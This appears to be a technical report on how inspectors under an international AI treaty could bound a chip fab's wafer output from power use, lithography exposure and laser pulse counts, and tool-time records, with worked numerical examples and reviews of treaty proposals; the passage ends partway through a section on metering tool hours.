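# Estimating a Chip Fab's Output from Tool Activity, Power, Water and Chemicals

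## What a fab makes and what inspectors would try to bound

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The operator ordinarily tracks how many chips it makes in its own production system and reports the number as customers and shareholders require. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would also make chip output subject to a treaty. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so states that agreed to limit or track those chips would want to know how many exist. An operator, or a government backing it, might then have a reason to report fewer than it made.

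Inspectors who do not trust the records can estimate a fab's output from what it uses. Every wafer requires machine time, electricity, very pure water, gases and chemicals. If inspectors measure these and know roughly how much one wafer needs, they can estimate how many wafers the fab processed. How accurate that estimate is depends mostly on engineering, starting with what happens to a wafer inside the fab.

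### How a wafer becomes chips

Wafers in a modern fab are usually 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. Each one arrives blank and polished, then goes through much the same cycle many times. A deposition tool lays a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor on the wafer. Another tool coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine, called a scanner, projects a pattern onto the resist with deep ultraviolet (DUV) or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and a developer washes part of the resist away. An etching tool removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Cleaning tools then strip off the remaining resist and rinse the wafer for the next round. In between, other machines implant charged atoms, heat the wafer, polish it flat or measure it for defects.

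Each resulting patterned level is a layer. An advanced processor has several dozen layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from an inspection software vendor, gives a total of more than 1,000 process steps for an advanced logic chip.

The whole sequence takes some months, so a fab's electricity use in a given month is a poor guide to its shipments that month unless it has been running steadily. For example, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and needs three months to finish each one would hold about 150,000 unfinished wafers at any moment. The electricity it used in June would go into wafers that entered in April and others that would leave in August. Inspectors would have to compare longer periods or keep their own account of work in progress.

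A die is one chip while it is still part of the wafer. A field is the rectangle that a scanner patterns at one time, at most 26 by 33 mm on current machines, and printing one field is called an exposure. A field may hold several small phone chips, while the largest AI chips fill nearly all of it. A wafer pass is one trip of one wafer through one tool for one process step, so it is the natural unit for machine time and most consumption. A finished wafer has gone through one wafer pass for each step in its recipe, plus one for each step the fab had to repeat.

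After the last layer, a probe tests each die electrically. The share of dies that work is the yield. A saw cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go on to packaging, where they get their connections and protective casing, and then to a final test. Packaging an AI chip also includes mounting the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from other fabs. Packaging often happens in a different building, sometimes in a different country.

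"Output" can refer to wafers started, wafers finished, dies, working dies or packaged chips, and an accurate figure for one can mislead inspectors about another. The declared output, meaning the figure that the operator reports and inspectors check, therefore needs a fixed unit. Wafers are the obvious choice because machine activity and utility use in a fab depend on how many wafers it processes. A scanner uses the same light on a die that will fail as on one that will work. Converting wafers to usable chips requires a yield figure, which the operator supplies. An inspector who doesn't accept that figure would have to assume that every die was good.

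### Ceiling, estimate and consistency test

Suppose a meter records a month's consumption E. Part of it is base load, b, which the fab uses even when it processes no wafers, because pumps, fans and cleanroom air conditioning run all the time. The rest is the marginal consumption m, the extra used for each wafer, multiplied by the number of wafers N. So E = b + mN, and

N = (E − b) / m.

Inspectors know E fairly well but know b and m only within a range. Their conclusions about N depend on how they treat that range.

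A best estimate puts the most likely values of b and m into the formula to get the most likely N. A ceiling is an output that the fab cannot have exceeded. To calculate it, inspectors have to use the smallest physically plausible base load and marginal consumption, because a cheating operator would run the fab as efficiently as possible. A consistency test calculates what the meter should show if the declaration is true and compares that with the actual reading.

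Being good at one of these jobs doesn't guarantee being good at another. A hypothetical fab shows why. Its operator declares 50,000 wafers a month, and its electricity meter reads 100 units. Inspectors estimate that the base load is 50 units, give or take 10, and that each thousand wafers adds 1 unit, give or take 10%.

The best estimate is (100 − 50) / 1, or 50 thousand wafers, exactly as declared. The ceiling is (100 − 40) / 0.9, or nearly 67,000. The slack, meaning the gap between the ceiling and the declared output, is almost 17,000 wafers a month, a third of the declared output. This makes the meter close to useless for setting a ceiling, even though its best estimate matches the declaration. That match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same reading is compatible with any declaration between about 36,000 and 67,000.

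Suppose the operator declares 50,000 wafers again the next month, but the meter rises to 106. If the base load has stayed the same, inspectors can compare the two months without knowing its size. The extra 6 units would correspond to between about 5,500 and 6,700 additional wafers, and the operator has declared none. This makes the meter a sharp test for changes in output, though a hot month or a newly installed tool could also account for the 6 units. Inspectors would at least have a specific increase to ask about. They would not detect an operator who had hidden 6,000 wafers every month from the beginning, because the reading would not have jumped.

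Inspectors can also set a ceiling on output by counting the scanners. Suppose a fab's scanners, running nonstop, could pattern 60,000 wafers a month. That ceiling is tighter than the electrical one, and inspectors can calculate it without measuring any consumption, provided they have found every scanner. But it stays at 60,000 whether the fab is full or half empty, so they can't use it to estimate actual production. They can use it only to disprove a declaration above 60,000, and nobody hiding output would declare that much.

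The ceiling is the most valuable of the three for a treaty, because it limits how much cheating could have gone unnoticed. It is also the hardest to establish, because an estimate can be slightly wrong and still be useful, while a ceiling has to hold in every case. If the assumed minimum base load is 40 units but the true base load is 35, more power was available for production than the calculation allowed, and output could have exceeded the ceiling.

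### What has been proposed

The AI treaty literature mostly mentions fab metering only as an item in a list. The most specific version is in an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker imagines an agreement under which states report their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. One way a state could cheat is to declare its machines truthfully but under-report their output. To counter this, Baker proposes putting instruments on the machines or their power systems, checking the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and continuously monitoring its perimeter for undeclared shipments. Baker also proposes countermeasures for undeclared machines inside a declared fab and for undeclared fabs, including checks of the building's layout and satellite surveillance.

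Baker describes the scheme as "not a policy suggestion" and uses it to show that methods from nuclear arms control could carry over. In a footnote, Baker judges that in-line instruments, combined with searches for hidden machines and other checks, appear capable of detecting an attempted violation at least 90% of the time. Baker gives no calculation of the instruments' contribution to that figure, and the appendix does not state how many wafers they could miss, which such a calculation would require.

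The same work addresses the related problem of how many chips inspectors would need to sample to detect a violation. Baker calculates that if the world held 2.5 billion AI chips and a serious violation needed between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips annually for a 90% chance of catching it. Inspectors would still want a bound on production, because they cannot sample chips that left the fab without being recorded.

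Portal monitoring, or checking what leaves through the gate, is less obviously suited to chips than it was to missiles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and in some cases X-ray any departing vehicle big enough to hold a relevant missile. Fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so 500 wafers fill 20 boxes, which fit in a van. Portal monitoring could still work if inspectors opened everything, but an independent estimate of the fab's output would make their task much easier.

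*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes the simplest proposal, that inspectors may be able to use a facility's floor area or its number of lithography machines to bound the chips it could produce. This is a true ceiling in the sense above, though the paper gives no numbers. Floor area seems much the weaker measure, since operators can pack tools more or less densely and a good part of a fab's floor holds no production tools. Counting lithography machines seems better because every wafer has to pass through them many times. Concealed manufacturing capability, the evasion Wasil and colleagues expect, would defeat either measure.

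The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues comes closest to legal text. Its Article VI would have a technical body monitor AI chip production from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. The article would halt production at any facility where tracking "is not feasible or implemented", and it would allow an executive council to cap the number of AI chips made each year. It leaves the monitoring methods and the definitions of a production facility and an AI chip to an annex that does not yet exist. Those details matter because a cap means little if no one can say by how much a fab might have exceeded it, and the rule about halting production requires someone to decide how imprecise tracking can be and still count as feasible.

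*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades such measures by technological readiness. It rates fab inspections, for example to check that a plant makes only a maximum number of chips, as "medium", meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. It rates verifying that a fab has shut down, by satellite or by its electricity use, as "high", meaning that there is no technological hurdle. We would expect this ordering from the formula. A fab that has been switched off uses almost nothing, and inspectors can see this without knowing the marginal consumption of a wafer, but they need both b and m to estimate a running plant's output.

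Other proposals put inspectors in fabs for a different purpose. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would register fabs and chip-making equipment and send inspectors at random to check that production lines are not making unregistered AI chips. Such a visit shows what a line is making that day but gives much less information about how many wafers it processed the month before. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list fab monitoring as one way to locate chips initially, after which cameras or on-chip mechanisms would track them.

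Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories and found fab inspections in three: Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and a long study from Oxford discussed below. Six of the eight include some form of production tracking. Two include caps on production, but neither of those two includes fab inspections, although the distinction between inspecting a fab and tracking its production is partly a matter of labels. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking every chip from fabrication onwards technically sufficient for now, because so few plants can make frontier chips and because governments can halt production as a last resort. Their argument is sound for chips that enter the tracking system, but it does not address the operator of a known, legal, monitored fab who runs some extra wafers and registers none of them.

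*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that secret chip production would make any accounting based on known chips misleading. It also offers a general principle that fits fab metering well, which is that when a key input is finite and known, the more of it the declared activities account for, the less remains for undeclared ones. For reasons of space, the study does not cover the chip supply chain and refers readers to other publications. Harack and colleagues expect leading chipmakers and their home governments, which guard their processes closely, to resist verification that could expose trade secrets. Any metering scheme will face this objection. A single meter on the incoming power line reveals little, while counters on every tool would give a tighter bound but also show a competitor a fair amount about the recipe.

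*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with chipmaking, but it focuses on integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with a chip between design and manufacture. It argues for layered checks, strictest for the most critical chips, though a fab could pass all of them even if it had made twice as many chips as it declared.

Baker, Wasil et al., Scher et al., and Barnett et al. all propose ways to monitor a fab's production, but none gives a worked example of bounding it, from a meter reading or machine count to a number of wafers with a margin of error.

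### What one per cent is worth

Whether a margin of error is acceptable depends on how many chips could be hidden within it, and even a few wafers can hold many AI chips. Treaty drafts usually use the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, as the yardstick. Its die has an area of 814 square millimetres. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 86 dies if rectangles could be cut from a disc without waste. A common approximation for the number of dies lost at the edge is πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of the die. This gives a loss of 23, leaving 63 dies. An unusable 3 mm rim and the narrow lanes for the saw reduce the total to about 60. This is an illustrative geometric calculation, not a manufacturer's count, but the true number is very unlikely to differ much.

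For a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month, 1% is 500 wafers, or about 30,000 dies of this size before yield loss. The table extends this example, assuming that all the hidden wafers carry H100-size dies. Its last row shows the slack that the scanner count left in the invented fab.

| Slack | Wafers a month | Dies a month | Dies a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 3,000 | 36,000 |
| 1% | 500 | 30,000 | 360,000 |
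| 5% | 2,500 | 150,000 | 1.8 million |
| 20% | 10,000 | 600,000 | 7.2 million |

Yield losses would lower the figures in the last two columns, perhaps by a lot for dies this large. Progress in chip design would raise them, since a wafer of newer chips holds more computing power than a wafer of H100s.

Scher and colleagues propose that any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. They chose 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would take to reach their draft's two thresholds for training runs. On their assumptions, it would need about a week to perform 10^22 arithmetic operations, the level at which monitoring would start, and two years to reach 10^24, above which training runs would be prohibited. Sixteen H100 dies take up about a quarter of one wafer. That is roughly five parts in a million of a month's output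 of 50,000 wafers, too small a share for a power or water meter to detect.

That standard is too strict for a fab meter, though, because the 16-chip threshold determines which clusters must be monitored, and inspectors would also look for illicit clusters by other means. A fairer test is whether the slack could supply a project big enough to matter. Baker's range for a serious violation, 10,000 to 100,000 chips, gives one possible size for such a project. At 1% slack, and before yield loss, the invented operator would reach the bottom of that range in ten days and the top in a little over three months. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about nine hours if it ran as efficiently as a cluster of 16, though in practice it would be slightly less efficient.

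Hidden chips also have to run somewhere, and inspectors may find them more easily there. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 are probably not much harder. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. An operator with 30,000 undeclared chips would therefore want to spread them across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several sites, each with around 5,000 chips, carry out one large training run together. Six such sites would hold the 30,000 chips that 1% slack allows in a month.

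The value of a tight bound also depends on how many existing chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. While that remains true, a state looking for secret computing power has easier options than cheating on wafer counts, and a 1% gap at one fab is a secondary problem. The gap would matter more once a treaty had found and registered the existing chips, because new production would then be the main way to build a hidden stock.

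The dies would also have to be packaged with memory before they could be used. For 30,000 extra processors a month, the operator in this example would need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, and room on an advanced packaging line, where the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC dominates. Inspectors could count at the memory plants and packaging lines too. But dies keep for years in a dry cabinet, so a state that expected to leave the treaty could store them until it did.

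## Counting lithography exposures

Wasil and colleagues suggest a ceiling based only on the number of scanners, which does not change when production falls. If inspectors also count each scanner's exposures, the ceiling falls with production, leaving less room for undeclared wafers. Lithography suits this counting partly because scanners have few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, and Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute put its share of immersion DUV shipments at 90% in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). An immersion scanner keeps a thin layer of water between its lens and the wafer, which lets it print finer detail than a "dry" one.

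### What a scanner does to one wafer

A robot places a resist-coated wafer on a stage, a table that the scanner can position to within nanometres. Sensors map the height of the wafer's surface and find marks left by earlier layers. The scanner uses these measurements to align the wafer with the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for this layer. *Photolithography Control System* (2024), an academic case study, treats alignment as the critical step because every layer has to line up precisely with the ones below it.

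The scanner then prints the first field. It lights a narrow strip of the mask at a time and moves the mask and wafer in step, so that the whole pattern sweeps across the field. The light comes in thousands of pulses a second, and a control system adjusts them so that each point on the resist gets the right dose. Dose is the light energy per unit of area, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). The stage moves to the next field and the scanner repeats the sweep until the pattern covers the wafer. The robot then unloads the wafer for developing. To save time, many scanners have two stages and measure one wafer while exposing another. A current EUV scanner can finish a wafer about every 16 seconds.

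Inspectors could count at several points in this sequence. A sensor on the robot would count wafer passes, one for each wafer loaded. Motion sensors on the stages could detect the sweep and step for each field, if inspectors excluded the stage that was only measuring. A light detector could register each field as a burst of pulses, count individual pulses, or add up their energy.

An inspector can estimate the number of wafers from a count of loads by assuming only the number of passes per wafer. Estimating it from a count of pulses also requires assumptions about the number of fields, the dose and the energy of each pulse. The practical advantage of pulses is that a DUV scanner's laser has its own maker, which in many cases already counts them.

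### From passes to a ceiling

Suppose the counters record P wafer passes over some period, and every relevant chip needs at least L. If the fab made N wafers in that time, they took at least N × L passes, and this cannot be more than P. So

N ≤ P / L.

Repeated layers and test wafers use passes too, but they only raise P. They make the ceiling looser without making it false.

L has to be the minimum number of passes per wafer because dividing by an average gives an estimate that the fab could have exceeded. For example, if a fab declares 25,000 wafers a month of an advanced chip needing 81 passes and 25,000 of a simple chip needing 40, its scanners should log 3.025 million passes. Dividing by the average of 60.5 passes per wafer gives the declared 50,000 wafers. But the same number of passes could have produced 10,000 advanced wafers and about 55,400 simple ones, over 15,000 more than declared.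 Dividing by 40 gives a ceiling of about 75,600, which holds for any mix of the two.

A ceiling of 75,600 is loose, but a treaty on AI chips need not limit the simple ones. Counting only the advanced chip raises L to 81 and lowers the ceiling to about 37,300 advanced wafers, against 25,000 declared. The operator could have reached that ceiling only by making none of the simple chips. If inspectors can confirm that 25,000 simple wafers left the building, they can subtract the million passes those wafers took, and the ceiling on advanced wafers drops to exactly 25,000.

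Inspectors have to add to P the passes already made on wafers that were unfinished when the period began, because an operator could finish many of these wafers in a month with few new passes. *Embracing Chaos* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a very large fab with about 250,000 unfinished wafers and about 100,000 finishing each month. If each wafer takes 81 passes and the unfinished ones are on average halfway through, they have already had about 10 million passes, more than the 8.1 million the scanners perform in a month. Over a year, in which the scanners perform about 97 million passes, this adds roughly 10% to the ceiling. Inspectors can remove most of that increase by counting the unfinished wafers at the end of the year and subtracting the passes already made on them.

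The formula also fails if some passes happen on scanners that nobody is counting. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two neighbouring fabs of SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced logic chips, joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between the buildings. One building is under US sanctions and works on advanced chips, while the other officially runs only older processes. Patel and colleagues argue that the two are effectively one fab. If inspectors counted passes in only one building, the operator could print some layers in the other, and true output could exceed P / L. Inspectors would have to count in both buildings or watch the bridge.

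### How many passes a wafer needs

The ceiling is only as accurate as the L value used to calculate it. Patel and Ahmad give about 81 masks for a design on TSMC's 5 nm process generation, to which the H100 belongs, and each mask requires another pass through the whole lithography sequence. (Generation names such as "5 nm" no longer correspond to any particular dimension on the chip.) Fedasiuk and Torres give more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip.

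SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, without any EUV machines. DUV light is too coarse to print the densest layers in one exposure, so the fab splits each of those patterns between several masks and prints them in turn, a technique called multi-patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres say that about a dozen critical layers need doubling or quadrupling. It is unclear whether their figure of 80 already includes these repeats. If it does not, the total would be between 92 and 116 exposures per wafer. The safe choice for a ceiling on output is 80, because a lower count per wafer gives a higher output estimate. If the true number is 116, that choice alone would put the ceiling 45% above real output.

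A fab with EUV can make an equivalent chip in fewer passes, because a layer printed with single-patterning EUV needs only one exposure. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, presents this as a selling point. Inspectors would therefore have to lower L whenever a fab installed EUV. But chipmakers also keep adding layers, which raises L. According to AllMind's *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*, ASML's management said, without giving figures, that its key customers had added EUV layers in 2025.

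The legal definition of an AI chip could affect the ceiling more than any of this. In its annual report for 2012, the laser maker Cymer put the total number of layers on a chip at 30 to 50. If a treaty also covered AI chips made on processes that old, inspectors could not safely assume more than 30 passes, and the ceiling would be 2.7 times as high as with L at 81.

Fedasiuk and Torres in effect apply the formula to all of China. They estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, each capable of 2.4 million passes a year, and that these could support "several million" wafers of 7 nm-class chips. Together the scanners could make 216 million passes a year, enough for 2.7 million wafers at 80 passes each or 1.9 million at 116. "Several million" is therefore on the high side unless simpler scanners print the less demanding layers, as they commonly do. Even at 1.9 million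 wafers a year, the fabs could meet Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies with one working die per wafer. Capacity gives a loose bound because the scanners also print their owners' other products and because the figures include time when the scanners are idle. Counting actual passes would exclude the idle time.

Inspectors could also count only EUV passes. Patel and Ahmad do not divide their 81 passes between EUV and DUV, so suppose for illustration that 14 are EUV. A fab making 50,000 wafers a month would then need 700,000 EUV passes, which five current scanners could handle, so inspectors would have five machines to watch instead of more than twenty. But each pass would matter more to the estimate. If the operator moved one EUV layer to the DUV machines, 700,000 EUV passes would be enough for about 53,800 wafers, nearly 8% above the supposed ceiling. One pass fewer out of 81 changes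 the result by little more than 1%. Counting both kinds would reveal the substitution, because two or more extra DUV passes would replace the missing EUV pass.

If the counters also recorded which mask was in the scanner, inspectors would hardly need L. A wafer is normally exposed through each of its masks once, so the number of passes made with any one mask limits how many wafers of that design the fab could have made. A design with 81 masks would give inspectors 81 counts of the same wafers, and the lowest would be the upper limit. This would take a lot of bookkeeping, because Patel and Ahmad say that a single fab runs dozens or hundreds of designs a year, and 100 designs would mean about 8,100 masks. A fab may also own several copies of one mask, and inspectors would have to add up their counts. But an operator with a secret set of masks would have to either keep them off the counted scanners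 or explain passes made with masks missing from the list.

### Fields and large dies

For the largest AI chips, inspectors can count dies without counting wafers first. The H100's die fills about 95% of a full 26 by 33 mm field (858 square millimetres), so a second one will not fit and each pass over one die takes one exposure. If F is the total number of fields exposed, and each die needs at least L exposures, then the number of dies, D, is limited by

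D ≤ F / L.

This requires no figure for wafers, dies per wafer or yield.

Fields that cross the wafer's edge make this limit looser. ASML bases its throughput specification for the NXE:3400B, an older EUV model, on 96 full-size fields per wafer. Their combined area is larger than the wafer, so many of them must extend past the edge. Only about 60 whole dies the size of an H100 fit. Fabs often print the incomplete fields anyway, because etching and polishing are more even when the pattern continues to the edge. In a fab that put 50,000 wafers a month through 81 passes each, counters would record about 389 million fields. The formula would then give a limit of 4.8 million dies, although the wafers have room for only 3 million. Inspectors could correct for this by recording the stage's position at each exposure and leaving out the fields that cross the edge.

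When dies are smaller, several share a field. Four dies of 12 by 16 mm fit in one field, for example, so the ceiling on such dies is 4F / L. Inspectors could get the number per field from the mask or a finished wafer. They could instead express the ceiling as an area, since L exposures yield at most 858 square millimetres of finished silicon, however the designer divides it. Area seems the better unit for AI processors built from several smaller dies, because the number of dies is a poor guide to computing power.

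Area is also a convenient measure for ASML's newest EUV machines, the EXE series. They are known as High-NA because their optics have a larger numerical aperture, which resolves finer detail, but their exposure field is half the usual size, at 26 by 16.5 mm. An H100-size die does not fit in that field, so a chipmaker would have to join two exposures or split the design into two dies. Inspectors should count each High-NA exposure as half a field. Mistakenly counting it as a whole field would make the ceiling too high, which is the harmless direction for an error.

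For now this hardly affects output. By the end of 2025, ASML's customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines. A single standard EUV scanner working nonstop could process that many in eleven weeks. ASML expects High-NA to start supporting high-volume production in 2027.

### Throughput and dose

Inspectors need to know how fast a scanner works only if they lack a reliable count of passes. They can use its speed to check whether a reported count is physically possible or, if they know only the number of machines, to set an upper limit on the fab's capacity.

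The table gives published speeds for several ASML models. The figures for the older EUV machines, the NXE:3400B and NXE:3400C, come from ASML's product pages. Those for the NXE:3600D and its successor, the NXE:3800E, come from Paul van Gerven's comparison in the trade magazine Bits&Chips. The High-NA speed is from ASML's annual report, and the DUV speed is from Fedasiuk and Torres. The NXE:3800F speed comes from a machine-generated summary in MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The last column is simple multiplication and assumes the machines never stop.

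| Scanner | Type | Wafers per hour | At a dose of | Passes in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | EUV | 125 | 20 mJ/cm² | 90,000 |
| NXE:3400C | EUV | 170 | 20 mJ/cm² | 122,000 |
| NXE:3400C | EUV | 135 | 30 mJ/cm² | 97,000 |
| NXE:3600D | EUV | 160 | 30 mJ/cm² | 115,000 |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | 220 | 30 mJ/cm² | 158,000 |
| NXE:3800F | EUV | 260 | not given | 187,000 |
| EXE:5200B | High-NA EUV | 175 | not given | 126,000 |
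| NXT:1980Fi | DUV immersion | 275–330 | not given | 198,000–238,000 |

Even a single model can have more than one published speed. ASML's report gives the full specification of the NXE:3800E as 220 wafers an hour, but the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says 230 in the same report. With the 14 EUV passes assumed earlier, five such scanners could pattern about 56,600 wafers a month at the first speed and 59,100 at the second. Inspectors estimating a ceiling would have to use the higher speed. Similarly, Fedasiuk and Torres call 2.4 million passes a year a theoretical ceiling for a DUV machine, but that figure corresponds to 275 wafers an hour, the bottom of their own range. At 330 wafers an hour, the ceiling would be 2.9 million passes.

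Lithography machines can also get faster after installation. In 2025 ASML upgraded NXE:3800E machines already in customers' fabs to the full specification, so a capacity figure from an earlier inspection would be out of date even if the fab still had the same machines. According to MarketBeat's summary, a 1,000-watt light source should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031.

Dose also affects speed, because a scanner with a given light source has to spend longer on a field that needs more light. According to the two specifications for the NXE:3400C, a wafer takes 21.2 seconds at 20 mJ/cm² and 26.7 seconds at 30 mJ/cm², so each extra mJ/cm² adds about 0.55 seconds. If the relation is linear, about 10 seconds per wafer are spent on work that does not depend on dose, such as moving the stage, and halving the dose from 30 to 15 mJ/cm² would raise the speed from 135 to about 195 wafers an hour.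 This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from two guaranteed minimum speeds. Still, it shows why a capacity ceiling calculated at the standard dose could be too low for a fab that used more sensitive resist.

### From pulses to wafers

Converting pulses to wafers takes more assumptions. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2012, its annual report to US regulators, lists an immersion laser that fires 6,000 pulses a second at a power of 60 or 90 watts. At 60 watts, each pulse carries 10 millijoules. Most of that light never reaches the wafer, because the scanner's optics and the mask absorb or block it. For illustration, assume that 10% arrives, the dose is 30 mJ/cm² and the scanner prints 96 full-size fields, each with an area of 8.58 square centimetres. Then

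pulses per pass = fields × dose × field area ÷ (pulse energy × share arriving)

= 96 × 30 × 8.58 ÷ (10 × 0.1) ≈ 24,700.

This leaves out the pulses fired while the strip of light enters and leaves each field, and those fired for calibration. If a wafer needs 80 passes, all on lasers of this kind, it takes close to 2 million pulses. A fab making 50,000 wafers a month would fire about 99 billion pulses a month.

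The table shows how many wafers that exact total could represent if inspectors read it from the lasers after the operator had secretly changed the settings.

| Settings | Pulses per pass | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 24,700 | 50,000 |
| Dose cut from 30 to 25 mJ/cm² | 20,600 | 60,000 |
| Laser at 90 watts, so 15 mJ per pulse | 16,500 | 75,000 |
| Only the 60 or so whole fields printed | 15,400 | 80,000 |
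| All three changes | 8,600 | 144,000 |

The number of wafers varies inversely with the dose, so a 1% error in the dose changes the result by about 1%. The figure in the last row is nearly three times the declared one. The fab would probably lack the scanners to process that many wafers, but the pulse count alone would not rule it out.

The laser's power is easier to change than the dose, because power is a setting, while the dose depends on the resist and too little light spoils the pattern. Cutting the dose does more harm in EUV. Patel and Ahmad note that at equal dose an EUV scanner delivers only a fourteenth as many photons as a DUV one, so chance variation in where they land already causes defects. The relative variation is proportional to one over the square root of the number of photons, so cutting the dose by a sixth would increase it by about 10%. An operator who did this might process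 more wafers but lose working dies to defects.

Measuring the energy of the light instead of counting pulses would remove the uncertainty about the laser's power, but not about the dose or the number of fields. Inspectors could measure both of these during a witnessed calibration run, in which they watch production to see what a known number of wafers consumes. However, the operator could change the settings after the inspectors left.

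Counting bursts looks more promising. The laser fires one burst for each field and pauses while the stage moves, so the number of bursts gives the number of fields whatever the dose or pulse energy. The longer pause between wafers could also mark each wafer pass. Inspectors could use the number of pulses per burst to check the dose. If that number fell by a sixth from one week to the next, they would know that something had changed and could still count the fields correctly.

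EUV light comes in pulses too. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and each droplet gives off a flash. At 220 wafers an hour, that is at most about 818,000 flashes per wafer. The same conversion applies, but it is harder because the mirrors lose reflectivity with use, so the share of light reaching the wafer drifts.

### Counts that suppliers already keep

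For many DUV lasers, a company outside the fab already counts the pulses and bills for them. Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013, introduced a service contract called OnPulse in 2007. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2009 describes running costs that "scale directly with pulse utilization", a price per pulse that falls each year, and continuous real-time monitoring of the laser. The contract still exists, and according to ASML's 2025 accounts (ASML, 2025), payment depends on the number of pulses counted from each light source and ASML invoices monthly.

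Cymer also sells more detailed data through SmartPulse, which lets chipmakers monitor the laser "in real-time, with field-to-field resolution", according to an announcement carried by Photonics Online (2015). That resolution should be enough to tell one field's burst from the next, although Cymer designed the product for process control and the announcement does not mention counting fields.

Billing records have an advantage that a treaty meter would lack at first, because the supplier and the customer have opposing interests in the count. The supplier loses money on every pulse it fails to count, and the customer has reason to dispute pulses it did not fire. Inspectors would still need to establish that the figures they saw were the real ones. Suppliers presumably also bill for pulses fired in tests and calibration, which would loosen an upper bound on exposures but not invalidate it.

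These records do not cover every machine. Many chipmakers use lasers from Cymer's Japanese competitor, Gigaphoton, and a Cymer customer can decline the contract and pay for parts as needed. In that case, parts orders offer a crude check. In 2009 Cymer estimated that a laser in production needed up to four new discharge chambers a year, depending on how much it fired. Repeated chamber orders for a supposedly idle laser would suggest that it was running, but at one chamber every three months, nobody could detect a few per cent of extra output.

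There is less public evidence for EUV. ASML states in its accounts that service contracts typically have a fixed price and that any variable part depends on "the performance of the system". It also attributes part of the 2025 growth in service and upgrade sales to certain customers using their lithography tools more. ASML evidently has some record of what its EUV machines do, since it reported the 400,000 wafers run on High-NA, but its accounts do not show that it charges by the wafer.

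All of this depends on the supplier's continued access to the machines, which export controls may end. Fedasiuk and Torres say that DUV scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often provides it on site in China. They want governments to stop ASML and other allied firms from servicing machines there that can make near-frontier chips. Such a ban might well reduce output, but it could also end the monthly pulse counts and the engineers' visits in a country whose fabs would most need checking under a treaty.

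## Metering the working hours of tools

A count of exposures covers only the scanners, but inspectors can measure working time on every tool in the fab. An etching tool that ran for 500 hours last month can have processed only a limited number of wafers, regardless of the production records. Fabs themselves track machine time closely because tools are so expensive. FabTime (2011), a company that sells management software to fabs, cites an estimate that tools make up as much as 75% of the cost of a new plant.

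### How fabs classify machine time

The common standard is E10, which the trade association SEMI first published in 1986. It sorts every tool-hour (one hour of one machine's time) into one of six states. The table lists the states as FabTime (2009) summarises them, with invented hours for a group of 25 DUV scanners over a 30-day month.

| State | What the tool is doing | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers, including repeated steps | 13,400 |
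| Standby | Ready to run, but short of wafers, an operator or supporting equipment | 2,360 |
| Engineering | Running experiments | 440 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance, new consumables, setup | 900 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repair, waiting for repair, checks afterwards | 540 |
| Non-scheduled | Unstaffed shifts and factory shutdowns | 360 |
| Total | | 18,000 |

Four terms for tool performance are easy to confuse. Throughput is the number of wafers a tool processes per hour while it is working. Capacity is the most wafer passes a tool or group could make in a given period. Availability is the share of time a tool is fit to work, and utilization is the share of that time it spends working. The scanners were fit to work during the first three states, for 16,200 hours, so their availability was 90%. FabTime leaves out engineering time when calculating utilization, which gives 13,400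 ÷ 15,760, or 85%.

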